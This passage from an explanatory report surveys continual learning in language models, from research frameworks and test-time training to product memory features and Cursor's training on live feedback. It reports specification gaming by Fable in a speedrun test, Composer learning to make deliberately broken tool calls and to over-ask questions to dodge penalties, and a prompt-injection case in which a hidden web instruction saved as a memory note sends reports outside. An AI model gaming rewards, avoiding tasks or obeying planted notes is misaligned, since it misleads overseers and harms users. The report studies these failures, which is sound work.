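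The second stage, dreaming, extends SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. While the model writes practice passages about recent information, the software activates a randomly chosen part of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software then selects the passages that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and tests and rewards them as SEAL does.

To test how well the framework prevents forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues taught models to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' training. When the models learned the languages one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains, but Hope with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages. In another test, Llama models with 3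 and 8 billion weights sorted texts into categories introduced in stages. Hope with sleep was more accurate than Hope alone and than an older method that penalises changes to important weights.

BABILong tests recall by scattering facts through very long documents. Hope's recall stayed almost perfect up to 10 million tokens, but the comparison was between small models fine-tuned for the benchmark and large models, such as GPT-4, that were not. On three shorter tests, adding levels of consolidation improved the results, while updating the slowest memory more often worsened them, since a memory that adapts faster also forgets sooner.

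The next table shows how often models correctly answered questions about passages they could no longer see. In the second column, the model trained on all 200 passages together, so those results measure capacity more than the ability to learn one passage after another.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
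| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, which is mainly a modified version of SEAL's method. The full framework beats SEAL by only 2 or 3 points. On eight ARC puzzles, sleep scored 80% to SEAL's 72.5%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

The gains in mathematics are also small. Consolidation without dreaming raised Qwen3-8B from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems across two papers. The next best method, another form of self-distillation, reached 76.6%, less than one problem behind. On the 2025 AIME, consolidation raised the original model's score by only 0.9 points. These tests provide little evidence about whether a model retains what it learned a month earlier, though consolidation may well be a good way to train one.

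The framework also postpones the capacity problem without solving it. The fast blocks can clear their extra weights because a slower block takes over the knowledge. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to, so as Behrouz and colleagues describe the procedure, it would have to keep growing. They suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and activating them as needed, which works until the spare weights run out. None of their main experiments runs long enough to reach that point.

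### Longer context or continual learning?

Apart from sleep, these designs work much like a longer context. A test-time-training layer begins every new text with fresh inner weights, and Tandon and colleagues' model also resets between documents. Unless it also kept notes, an agent with either design would start its second session with nothing learned from the first, so it would show no gain over a stateless baseline.

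| Design | What changes in use | How often | Weights in tested models | What carries over to the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time-training layers | small models inside the layers | every 16 tokens | 125 million–1.3 billion | nothing |
| Titans | a separate memory network | every token | 170–760 million | no useful gain in one small test |
| End-to-end test-time training | feed-forward layers in the last quarter | about every 1,000 tokens | 125 million–3 billion | nothing |
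| Hope with sleep | feed-forward blocks, then extra weights | at different intervals | 1–8 billion | the extra weights |

Tandon and colleagues nevertheless call their work continual learning. They argue that people learn from their own lives without separating training from use, whereas a chatbot would be the same for every user even if its developer retrained it every hour. Resetting is also a choice, since an operator could save an agent's fast weights after each session and reload them before the next. In a robotics experiment that Tandon and colleagues cite, a model that trained on its video feed improved much more without resets.

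For their 760-million-weight language model, the saved weights would take up 176 MB (88 million numbers at two bytes each), however much the agent had read. But the model has only learned to make a limited number of updates in a row. A text of 128,000 tokens requires about 128 updates. The largest set of experience in Gou and colleagues' study, with 61.7 million tokens, would require about 60,000, and nobody has shown that the weights would still be useful after that many.

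Fast weights answer part of Steven Byrnes's objection to frozen models, that a transformer can't reproduce a long series of weight updates within its layers. Fast weights are actually updated as the model runs, and each update starts from the result of the last. In *Titans*, Behrouz and colleagues also state a theorem that their memory can track some changing situations that a standard transformer cannot follow in a single pass. But the slow weights still determine what the memory can store and how it learns. If the model didn't learn in training how to build up a new branch of mathematics step by step, updating the memory more often may not help.

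Developers already use simpler versions of these memories in large models. Tandon and colleagues say that Gated DeltaNet was tested at large scale in Kimi Linear, and Mamba 2 in Nemotron-H. Qwen3.5, the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, also has linear-attention layers whose memory fades. In such models, the fixed-size memory mainly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, and the released weights stay frozen in use.

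It is uncertain whether the more ambitious designs would work at the scale of the strongest models. Tandon and colleagues expect theirs to keep pace with full attention in large training runs, because its advantage shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights and then nearly levelled off. Their largest model had only 3 billion weights, so this is a long extrapolation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't check whether any of them uses fast weights.

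There is even less evidence on agents. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies a Titans-style memory to offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recordings of past behaviour instead of making its own attempts. The language experiments all use text that somebody else wrote or practice material with known answers. Learning from an agent's own trials poses an extra problem, because training a model to predict text treats failed and successful attempts alike. This probably also explains why ordinary fine-tuning on Gou and colleagues' records failed. The slow weights would have to be trained in advance, probably on many long series of trials and their outcomes, so that the model acts differently after an error message.

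## Case reports from scientific and engineering research

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Language models also work on problems that nobody has solved, by running an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next one. Some systems that work this way have found better algorithms and recipes than any person had. This doesn't prove that they learned, because a system can keep finding better solutions without getting better at searching for them.

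### The AlphaEvolve loop

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any new version and scores it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Software takes one program to improve, and several others for inspiration, from a database of earlier versions. It puts them into a prompt with their scores.
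2. A frozen language model proposes changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro adds occasional better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail early.
4. The software adds promising versions to the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

In one illustration, the prompt shows an image classifier with 79.6% accuracy and a newer version with 86.2%. The model suggests adding layers to the newer one, along with a setting that discourages overfitting.

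Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years. The loop doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open system, used open-weight models to match or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

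In such a loop, results accumulate in the database while the model's weights stay the same. The model can still learn in context while it works on one problem, because the scores in the prompt show which ideas have worked. AlphaEvolve can also have the model write instructions for itself and keep the ones that help, which comes closer to recording a lesson. But the next problem comes with a new starting program and a new evaluator, and a database of circle-packing solutions is of little use for multiplying matrices. When Google Cloud says the feedback loop allows the system to "learn and improve over time", the improvement it describes is in the algorithms the user started with.

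Users do some of the learning. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. Those experts would presumably set up their next problem faster, even if AlphaEvolve started from scratch.

### Search without learning

A rising best score can come from luck alone. If every attempt gets a uniformly random score between 0 and 1, the best of *N* attempts averages *N*/(*N* + 1). This average is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred, although the hundredth attempt is no better on average than the first. Even random edits can produce steady progress if each one starts from the best version so far, which is usually more efficient than starting again.

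Search produces a better solution, while learning produces a system that would do better from the same starting point. AlphaEvolve may do both. When Novikov and colleagues changed one component at a time, results got worse without the reuse of earlier programs, without the detailed prompts, and with weaker models. The history of earlier programs therefore helps, but these tests don't show whether the model drew lessons from it or just had a better program to edit.

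Other comparisons suggest that much of the benefit comes from simple search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple methods against purpose-built systems with the same budget. One method sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. The other showed the model some of its earlier working programs and asked for more. In every setting, at least one of these methods matched or beat the purpose-built system. Changing the problem setup, which is usually a person's job, improved the results of both kinds of system. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) also found that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

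Sometimes the search doesn't need a language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm, which edits and recombines candidates at random, scored 47% higher than the language model's loop on how much information the codes could hold, using 14,000 evaluations compared with the loop's 213,000. But that measure doesn't account for how well the codes resist errors. In two cases where the language model had failed, another genetic algorithm found working codes, but they scored at most 4.0 on an overall figure of merit, compared with 12.0 for the language model's best code elsewhere.

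### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, kept the idea of building on earlier solutions but also trained the model on its own attempts. Their method, TTT-Discover, works on one problem at a time. In each of 50 rounds, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, makes 512 attempts. The software scores them and updates a LoRA adapter. It then picks earlier solutions as starting points for the next round, favoring those that have led to good results but also giving some weight to those rarely tried.

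The training rule differs from GRPO because only the best solution counts. If four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting the mean gives them credits of −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. TTT-Discover first replaces each score *R* with *e*^(*βR*), which stretches the differences at the top, and then compares each result with the group's average:

credit = *e*^(*βR*) ÷ mean of *e*^(*βR*) − 1.

With *β* = 2, the credits are −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so training reinforces only the best attempt. The software adjusts *β* during training, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

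A run costs about $500. The table compares results on three mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also attempted. The Erdős problem is to find how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread, and the other two concern functions combined with shifted copies of themselves. The AlphaEvolve figures come from a later version of the system, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes.

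| Method | Model | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve, an open imitation | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 independent attempts | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
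| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set records on two of the three problems, but this doesn't establish that weight updates beat a frozen model. The systems used different models, and independent attempts by the frozen gpt-oss-120b already beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem. OpenEvolve used the same model and number of attempts as TTT-Discover, but its prompts grew so long that the token limit cut off many answers. On packing 26 or 32 circles into a square, TTT-Discover with the much smaller Qwen3-8B only matched AlphaEvolve's results.

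A separate test, which gave every version of the method the same number of attempts, comes closer to isolating the effect of the weight updates. The task was to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The fastest human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Weights | Starting point of each attempt | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| frozen | the original task | 5,352 |
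| trained | the original task | 5,274 |
| frozen | an earlier solution | 2,061 |
| trained | an earlier solution | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the kernel 2.6 times as fast without any training. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but combining it with the reuse of solutions cut the time by another 42%. With frozen weights, the average and best attempts stopped improving, so the weight updates seem to have made the model better at proposing kernels. The training rule also mattered, because when Yuksekgonul and colleagues rewarded average scores, the best time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with frozen weights.

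However, this comparison covers only one problem, with one reported result for each version, and a single lucky kernel can change the outcome of a run. The frozen model also received only an earlier kernel to improve, without a record of its other attempts and why they failed. In the Apple experiments, records of past attempts helped a frozen model more than training did, so providing one here could have changed the result substantially.

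The results also don't show that the trained model would be better at the next problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed the method to produce one excellent solution, after which the adapter is no longer needed. The kernel they tuned for Nvidia's H100 processor also beat the best human entry on three other processors, but that doesn't show that the model learned anything it could apply to other problems. They cite earlier work in which training on a single mathematics exercise improved a model's results on others, which makes some transfer between problems plausible.

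The method is also limited to problems with a graded score, because a pass-or-fail result gives it too little information to learn from. It may come to need less computation. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with five adapters at once to keep its attempts varied, and matched the circle-packing record within six rounds of 64 attempts. A run took about 32 hours on one graphics processor.

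### A protein laboratory

Programs are easy to test, but most sciences need physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reports that GPT-5 ran such experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The task was to find a cheaper mixture for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid containing the machinery of cells rather than in living cells.

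According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and designed the next mixtures. Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients, kept them warm, measured how brightly the samples glowed and returned the results. Over six months and six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, according to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration*. The gu-log blog post *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026) notes that people still had to carry reagents and load plates.

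SynBioBeta reports that the ingredients for one gram of a standard fluorescent protein cost $422 with the new mixture, compared with a previous best of $698. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that each litre yielded 27% more protein. If both figures describe the same mixture, the higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by 21%, and the mixture must also have been about 23% cheaper per litre.

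OpenAI's announcement describes models that "learn from the results". GPT-5 was a finished model, so whatever it learned between rounds presumably reached it as data in its context. It very likely used those data, but with around 6,000 mixtures per round, a standard statistical optimiser might also have found a large saving. GPT-5 could also have drawn on biochemistry it knew from training. The 40% reduction is measured against the previous best recipe, which is a useful comparison for buyers of proteins, but measuring how much GPT-5 learned would require comparing it with a copy that never saw the earlier results. The result also covers only one protein, and another might need a different mixture.

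### A training script and a score

Machine-learning research suits agents because the whole experiment runs on a computer. Lance Martin of Anthropic, who ran the database test described earlier, also tried Fable 5 on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge. The agent edits a training script to produce the best possible language model within ten minutes of training on eight H100 processors. The model must fit into 16 MB and is scored on how well it predicts web text.

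BestHub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* summarizes Martin's June 2026 article "Designing loops with Fable 5", in which an agent had up to eight hours to improve a script, enough for at most 48 full training runs. A separate grader let the agent stop only after it had met nine criteria, such as completing 20 experiments. Fable 5 improved the script about six times as much as the older Opus 4.7 did.

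The two models also chose different experiments. Opus 4.7 made a modest gain early on and then kept adjusting numbers, while Fable 5 preferred to change the structure of the model. BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* recounts that Fable 5 persisted when compressing the weights temporarily made results worse, and this led to the larger gain. Fable 5 seems to have used its experimental results well, but it may also have known from the start which changes were likely to work. The summaries give the ratio without the underlying scores or the number of runs. Both models kept their history, so the test does not compare the same model with and without experience.

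*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar, independent test with a smaller improvement. Agents tried to train an image classifier faster. Fable lowered the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve it. But some of Fable's apparent gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade its work. Fable had learned from its experiments how to raise its score, but not always in the way the researchers wanted.

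### Research without a score

Most research doesn't come with an evaluator. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Original authors of both papers graded the results as conference reviewers.

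Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics processors, web access and AI reviewers for its drafts. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The organisers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

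The agents' main weakness was interpreting their experiments. In the personas project, the agent had planned to compare three methods over about two days, but dropped two of them after five hours because the first looked promising. The agent in the other project tested six approaches within 14 hours, rejected them all and spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result that its tests were too small to support.

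An agent that treats a negative result from a weak test the same as one from a strong test will abandon many good ideas. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a quick test detects a real effect only 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After a negative result, the idea still has a 42% chance of being right. If the test detected a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower that chance to about 10%.

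More memory might not have helped, because the agents already had the relevant criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Lost context may not explain the failures either, because the two papers failed in the same ways even though the software bug restarted one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, losing some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 trials.

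A repeat of one project using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software had similar results, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, much of it trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

The evidence is limited because there were only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The organisers disclosed this and published the reviews. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at working out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games. Players of those games eventually find out whether they have won, but the agents in this study had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question. Kirgis and colleagues didn't try updating the weights,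 so their results can't show whether frozen weights caused the failures.

### A run with the history removed

Case reports are good evidence that a result is possible but poor evidence of how often it happens, because developers choose which cases to publish. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the one that gets in. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting every task they tried, including a second kernel competition where they did not beat the best human entry.

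To separate search from learning, researchers could give one model the same problem, tools, evaluator and computing budget in four kinds of run:

| What the system has before each new attempt | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| only the original problem | – |
| the best solutions so far | the value of building on earlier solutions |
| the best solutions and a record of all experiments, including failures | learning in context |
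| the same, plus weights trained on those experiments | learning through weight updates |

The kernel test covered the first two rows and a version of the last row without the full record. Researchers should add a run with an ordinary optimiser, such as a genetic algorithm, to show whether the problem needs a language model. A laboratory could divide the plates in each round between these methods so that they all use the same reagents and equipment.

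The systems would then move on to a related problem without their solutions to the first. One copy of each system would keep its notes or trained weights, and another would start fresh. The researchers would score each copy's first attempts, before it had learned anything from the new problem, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. If the experienced copy did better, it would have learned something about how to investigate problems of that kind. Repeating all four kinds of run five times would cost roughly $10,000 per problem at TTT-Discover's price, or somewhat more with long records in the prompt.

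## Products in use and how they are tested

Many people now use assistants that remember them between sessions. According to developers' documentation at the end of 2026, the memory features of the leading products store text and do not change the model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has changed the weights of two of its models by training them on live feedback from users, with a new version every few hours.

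### What assistants and coding agents keep

With ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, the model saved facts to a list when a user asked it to remember something or gave a strong hint. Such a list soon goes out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the feature's successor, a background process that reviews past conversations and rewrites what the system remembers about the user. For example, if a note says that someone is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to say that they went.

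Coding agents keep their notes in files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in Claude Code, users write standing instructions, and the model adds its own notes on build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. Each session starts with the instructions and up to 200 lines or 25 KB of an index of the notes in context. The model opens the more detailed files when it needs them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature for Codex, which writes notes in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while.

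According to GitHub (2026), Copilot stores facts about a codebase, which all its contributors can see, and personal preferences, which only their owner can see. Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code before relying on it, and GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. The check helps against concept drift, but only where the code can confirm or contradict the fact.

For companies that build their own agents, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that several agents can share. A store holds up to 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each. A full store is therefore about 50 times the size of a million-token context, so the agent has to choose which files to open. Over time, the notes accumulate duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a cleanup job, still in research preview, in which a model reads the store and up to 100 past sessions,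 then writes a reorganised copy of the store. This job changes only text, whereas the dreaming stage of Google's sleep framework trains weights.

| Product | What it keeps | Who writes it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | a summary of the user, saved memories, past chats | the model | correct the summary, delete memories and chats |
| Claude Code | instructions and notes for each project | the user and the model | edit or delete any file |
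| Codex | notes from past conversations | the model | inspect the files, switch memory on or off |
| Copilot | facts about a codebase, personal preferences | the model | delete their own preferences, switch off a codebase's facts |
| Claude Managed Agents | shared stores of text files | agents and developers | edit files, restore old versions, make a store read-only |

OpenAI may also use personal ChatGPT conversations and memories to train its models unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. By default, it doesn't train on business accounts' content. Training on conversations and memories may improve a later model for everyone, but it is not how ChatGPT remembers a particular person.

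### Training on live feedback

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

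0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs feedback on the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected far fewer. If they had previously accepted 30 out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

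Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe it, each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. Its software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of automated tests, and Cursor releases it if the results show no significant decline.

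Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates this account to March 2026, gives keeping an edit and sending a dissatisfied follow-up as examples of user reactions. In a live-user test comparing versions of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These changes are modest, and the post doesn't give the number of updates or users behind them.

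Training on live feedback also taught Composer two bad habits. One was deliberately making a broken tool call when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor at first discarded any example that contained one. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, trying a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

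The other habit was harder to spot. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and Composer's rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The problem in both cases was that the model earned more reward by avoiding the task than by attempting it. The same incentive is useful for Tab, because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion and making none is often the best choice.

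### One shared model or one for each user

Cursor gives all users of a version the same weights. Updates teach the model what users have in common, and details about one user or project are kept in notes. If a programmer explains on Monday that her company stores prices in cents, her correction is a tiny part of the billions of tokens used for the next update. On Tuesday the model may be slightly better at handling corrections in general, but it is unlikely to apply hers unless it can read a note about it.

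Each version of Composer is frozen between updates. Cursor repeats the usual process of collecting transcripts and retraining, but in hours instead of months. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to a model that learns from the setting in which it is used.

Extending this to individuals would leave too little data to train on. Jackson and colleagues found that live feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and one person can't produce billions of tokens every five hours. Methods that learn more from each attempt, such as self-distillation, might need less data, but Cursor's results don't show whether they do.

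### Why developers hold back

Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to run. A server normally processes many users' requests together, so it can load each weight once and use it for all of them. If every user had different weights, the server would have to load a different set for each user's request. The 70-billion-weight model from the theory section takes 140 GB, so a million personal copies would take 140 million GB. A LoRA adapter with 0.4% as many weights would need about 0.5 GB per user, and all users could still share the original model. But the provider would have to store, load and test a million adapters, whereas a page of notes takes a few kilobytes.

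Sharing one model avoids this cost but creates a privacy problem. A model trained on one customer's confidential code might reproduce part of it for another customer. Notes are easier to keep apart, and GitHub restricts what Copilot learns about a codebase to that codebase. Notes still carry risks, though. Codex can build notes from what appears on the user's screen, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that other programs on the computer can read the resulting files.

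Deleting personal information is hard even when it is stored as text. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any file or connected app that contains it. If a company had trained the fact into a shared model, the company would have no comparable list of places to look.

Forgetting and retesting add to the cost of every update, and Tablan and colleagues consider the total too high for many organisations. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said in an interview with the company that users trust a model partly because what worked yesterday should work today, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. But a frozen model that keeps notes may also give two people different answers, because its notes about them differ.

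### Safety tests and the version in use

Safety test results apply to the version tested, and at one version every five hours, Composer could go through 67 versions during a two-week review. Cursor's automated tests are meant to catch a version that is worse than the one before it, but losses too small to detect could still add up over a hundred updates, which take about three weeks at this pace. Comparing new versions with a fixed earlier version would make such a decline easier to see. The post on Composer describes checks for declines in performance but doesn't mention safety tests.

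A system's behavior can also drift while its weights stay the same. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which software condensed a model's running memory and lost 60% of the facts in it. Rules about how the model should behave also disappeared without warning. An agent might pass a test with the instruction "never delete customer records" in its context and lose that instruction a week later.

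Notes can also carry an attack from one session to the next. An agent might read a web page containing a hidden instruction to send reports to an outside address, and save the instruction as a note. Anthropic warns that the agent would treat the note as trusted memory in later sessions, and recommends giving agents read-only access to any store they don't need to change. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a test in which engineers planted notes that contradicted the code, with misleading references, to see how Copilot would handle them.

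Anthropic and OpenAI advise users not to rely on learned notes for essential rules. OpenAI tells Codex users to keep required guidance in documents that the team maintains. Anthropic says Claude Code treats even a user's written instructions as context, which the model may fail to follow. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, users need a separate program that runs before the action.

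Fan and colleagues, whose Qwen model edited its own weights, want a person to approve every weight update after tests of its safety as well as its performance. The Rio Times points out that their experiments measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. A person could approve occasional versions of a shared model, though Cursor's pace of nearly five a day would leave little time for each. If a million users each had a model that changed every night, a million versions would need approval every morning, so approval would have to rely on automatic tests, with people checking a sample.

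The main advantage of notes is that people can understand them. A manager can judge whether a rule about refunds is right, but nobody can tell just by reading the edit that adding 0.5 to a setting in every linear-attention layer will help a model finish its answers. Notes can also be traced and undone. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can trace a note to the agent and session that wrote it, restore an earlier version or remove sensitive content from the history. The cleaning job leaves the original store untouched, so a developer can discard the result. Fan and colleagues say that their edits can be undone too, "like a commit", which is a recorded change to a program.

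This advantage shrinks as the notes grow. A full Anthropic store of 50 million tokens would hold about 37 million English words and take around 2,500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Developers can review the cleaning job's changes or let it update the memory automatically (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026), and many will presumably choose the automatic option. ChatGPT users see even less, because the summary may omit things the system remembers, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it.

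Testers also can't predict all of the notes' effects by reading them. In the Apple experiments described earlier, an agent with records of past successes began to skip useful checks, although none of the records contained an instruction to do so. Testers would need to examine the model together with its accumulated notes, for example by repeating the original safety tests with a sample of real memory stores attached.

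### What usage figures can't show

Developers have published large gains. Anthropic reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that use memory. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests of dreaming. But Anthropic doesn't give the starting rates or describe the comparisons, and customers who saw no benefit are unlikely to appear in an announcement.

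OpenAI's figures come from more systematic tests. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for its 2025 and 2026 memory systems:

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

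These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses what people have told it, for example that they are vegetarian. An assistant could get a perfect score and still repeat a failed approach to a bug, because the tests don't require it to learn anything by trial and error.

Ordinary use also doesn't show how the same agent would perform without its memory. Suppose a company's agent completes 60% of its tasks in January and 75% in June, after six months of taking notes. The company may also have switched to a newer model during that time, and its staff may have learned to write clearer requests. If the same agent would have completed 73% in June with its memory wiped, the notes account for only 2 of the 15 percentage points gained.

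Cursor's comparison of Composer versions on live users avoids some of these problems, but its measures can still mislead. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones, or 75% overall. If the agent starts asking questions instead of editing on half of the hard tasks, the share of edits that users keep rises to 80%, even though its edits are no better. Composer did learn to avoid hard edits by asking questions, though nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's published figures.

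Companies that use these products can measure the missing baseline themselves, because Claude Code and Codex both let users turn memory off. A team could turn it off for a random half of its tasks over a month, using the same model throughout, and compare the two halves. The difference would be a fair estimate of how much the notes help with that team's own work.

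## What experts expect from scale and from new designs

No controlled comparison has yet followed an agent for six months or more, the time many new employees take to become fully productive. Researchers' expectations for such periods rest on argument and extrapolation. Some think larger models with longer contexts will learn well enough on the job. Others think that the lessons must be trained into the weights, or that developers must stop separating training from use.

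### Learning within a longer context

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the summer of 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems, according to the publication *Transformer*. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks progress depends mainly on computing power, large and varied data, and a training goal that developers can keep scaling up, and much less on clever new methods.

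Amodei expects reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks to give models skills that extend to tasks outside the training, as broader data did in pre-training. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. After GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web, models began to continue patterns they had never seen in that form, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Companies started reinforcement learning with mathematics contests and have since added code and many other tasks.

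He says learning in context is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker" and shorter-term. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for AI systems to reach the level of Nobel Prize winners. He also sees a good chance that companies will solve continual learning within one or two years, possibly just by making contexts longer.

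Amodei's main example is coding. Programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code in its context. Patel objected that programming is unusual, since the code records much of what a newcomer needs to know. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei answered that a model could study past edits, read viewers' reactions and question the staff. So they disagree partly about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is recorded in a form that a model can read.

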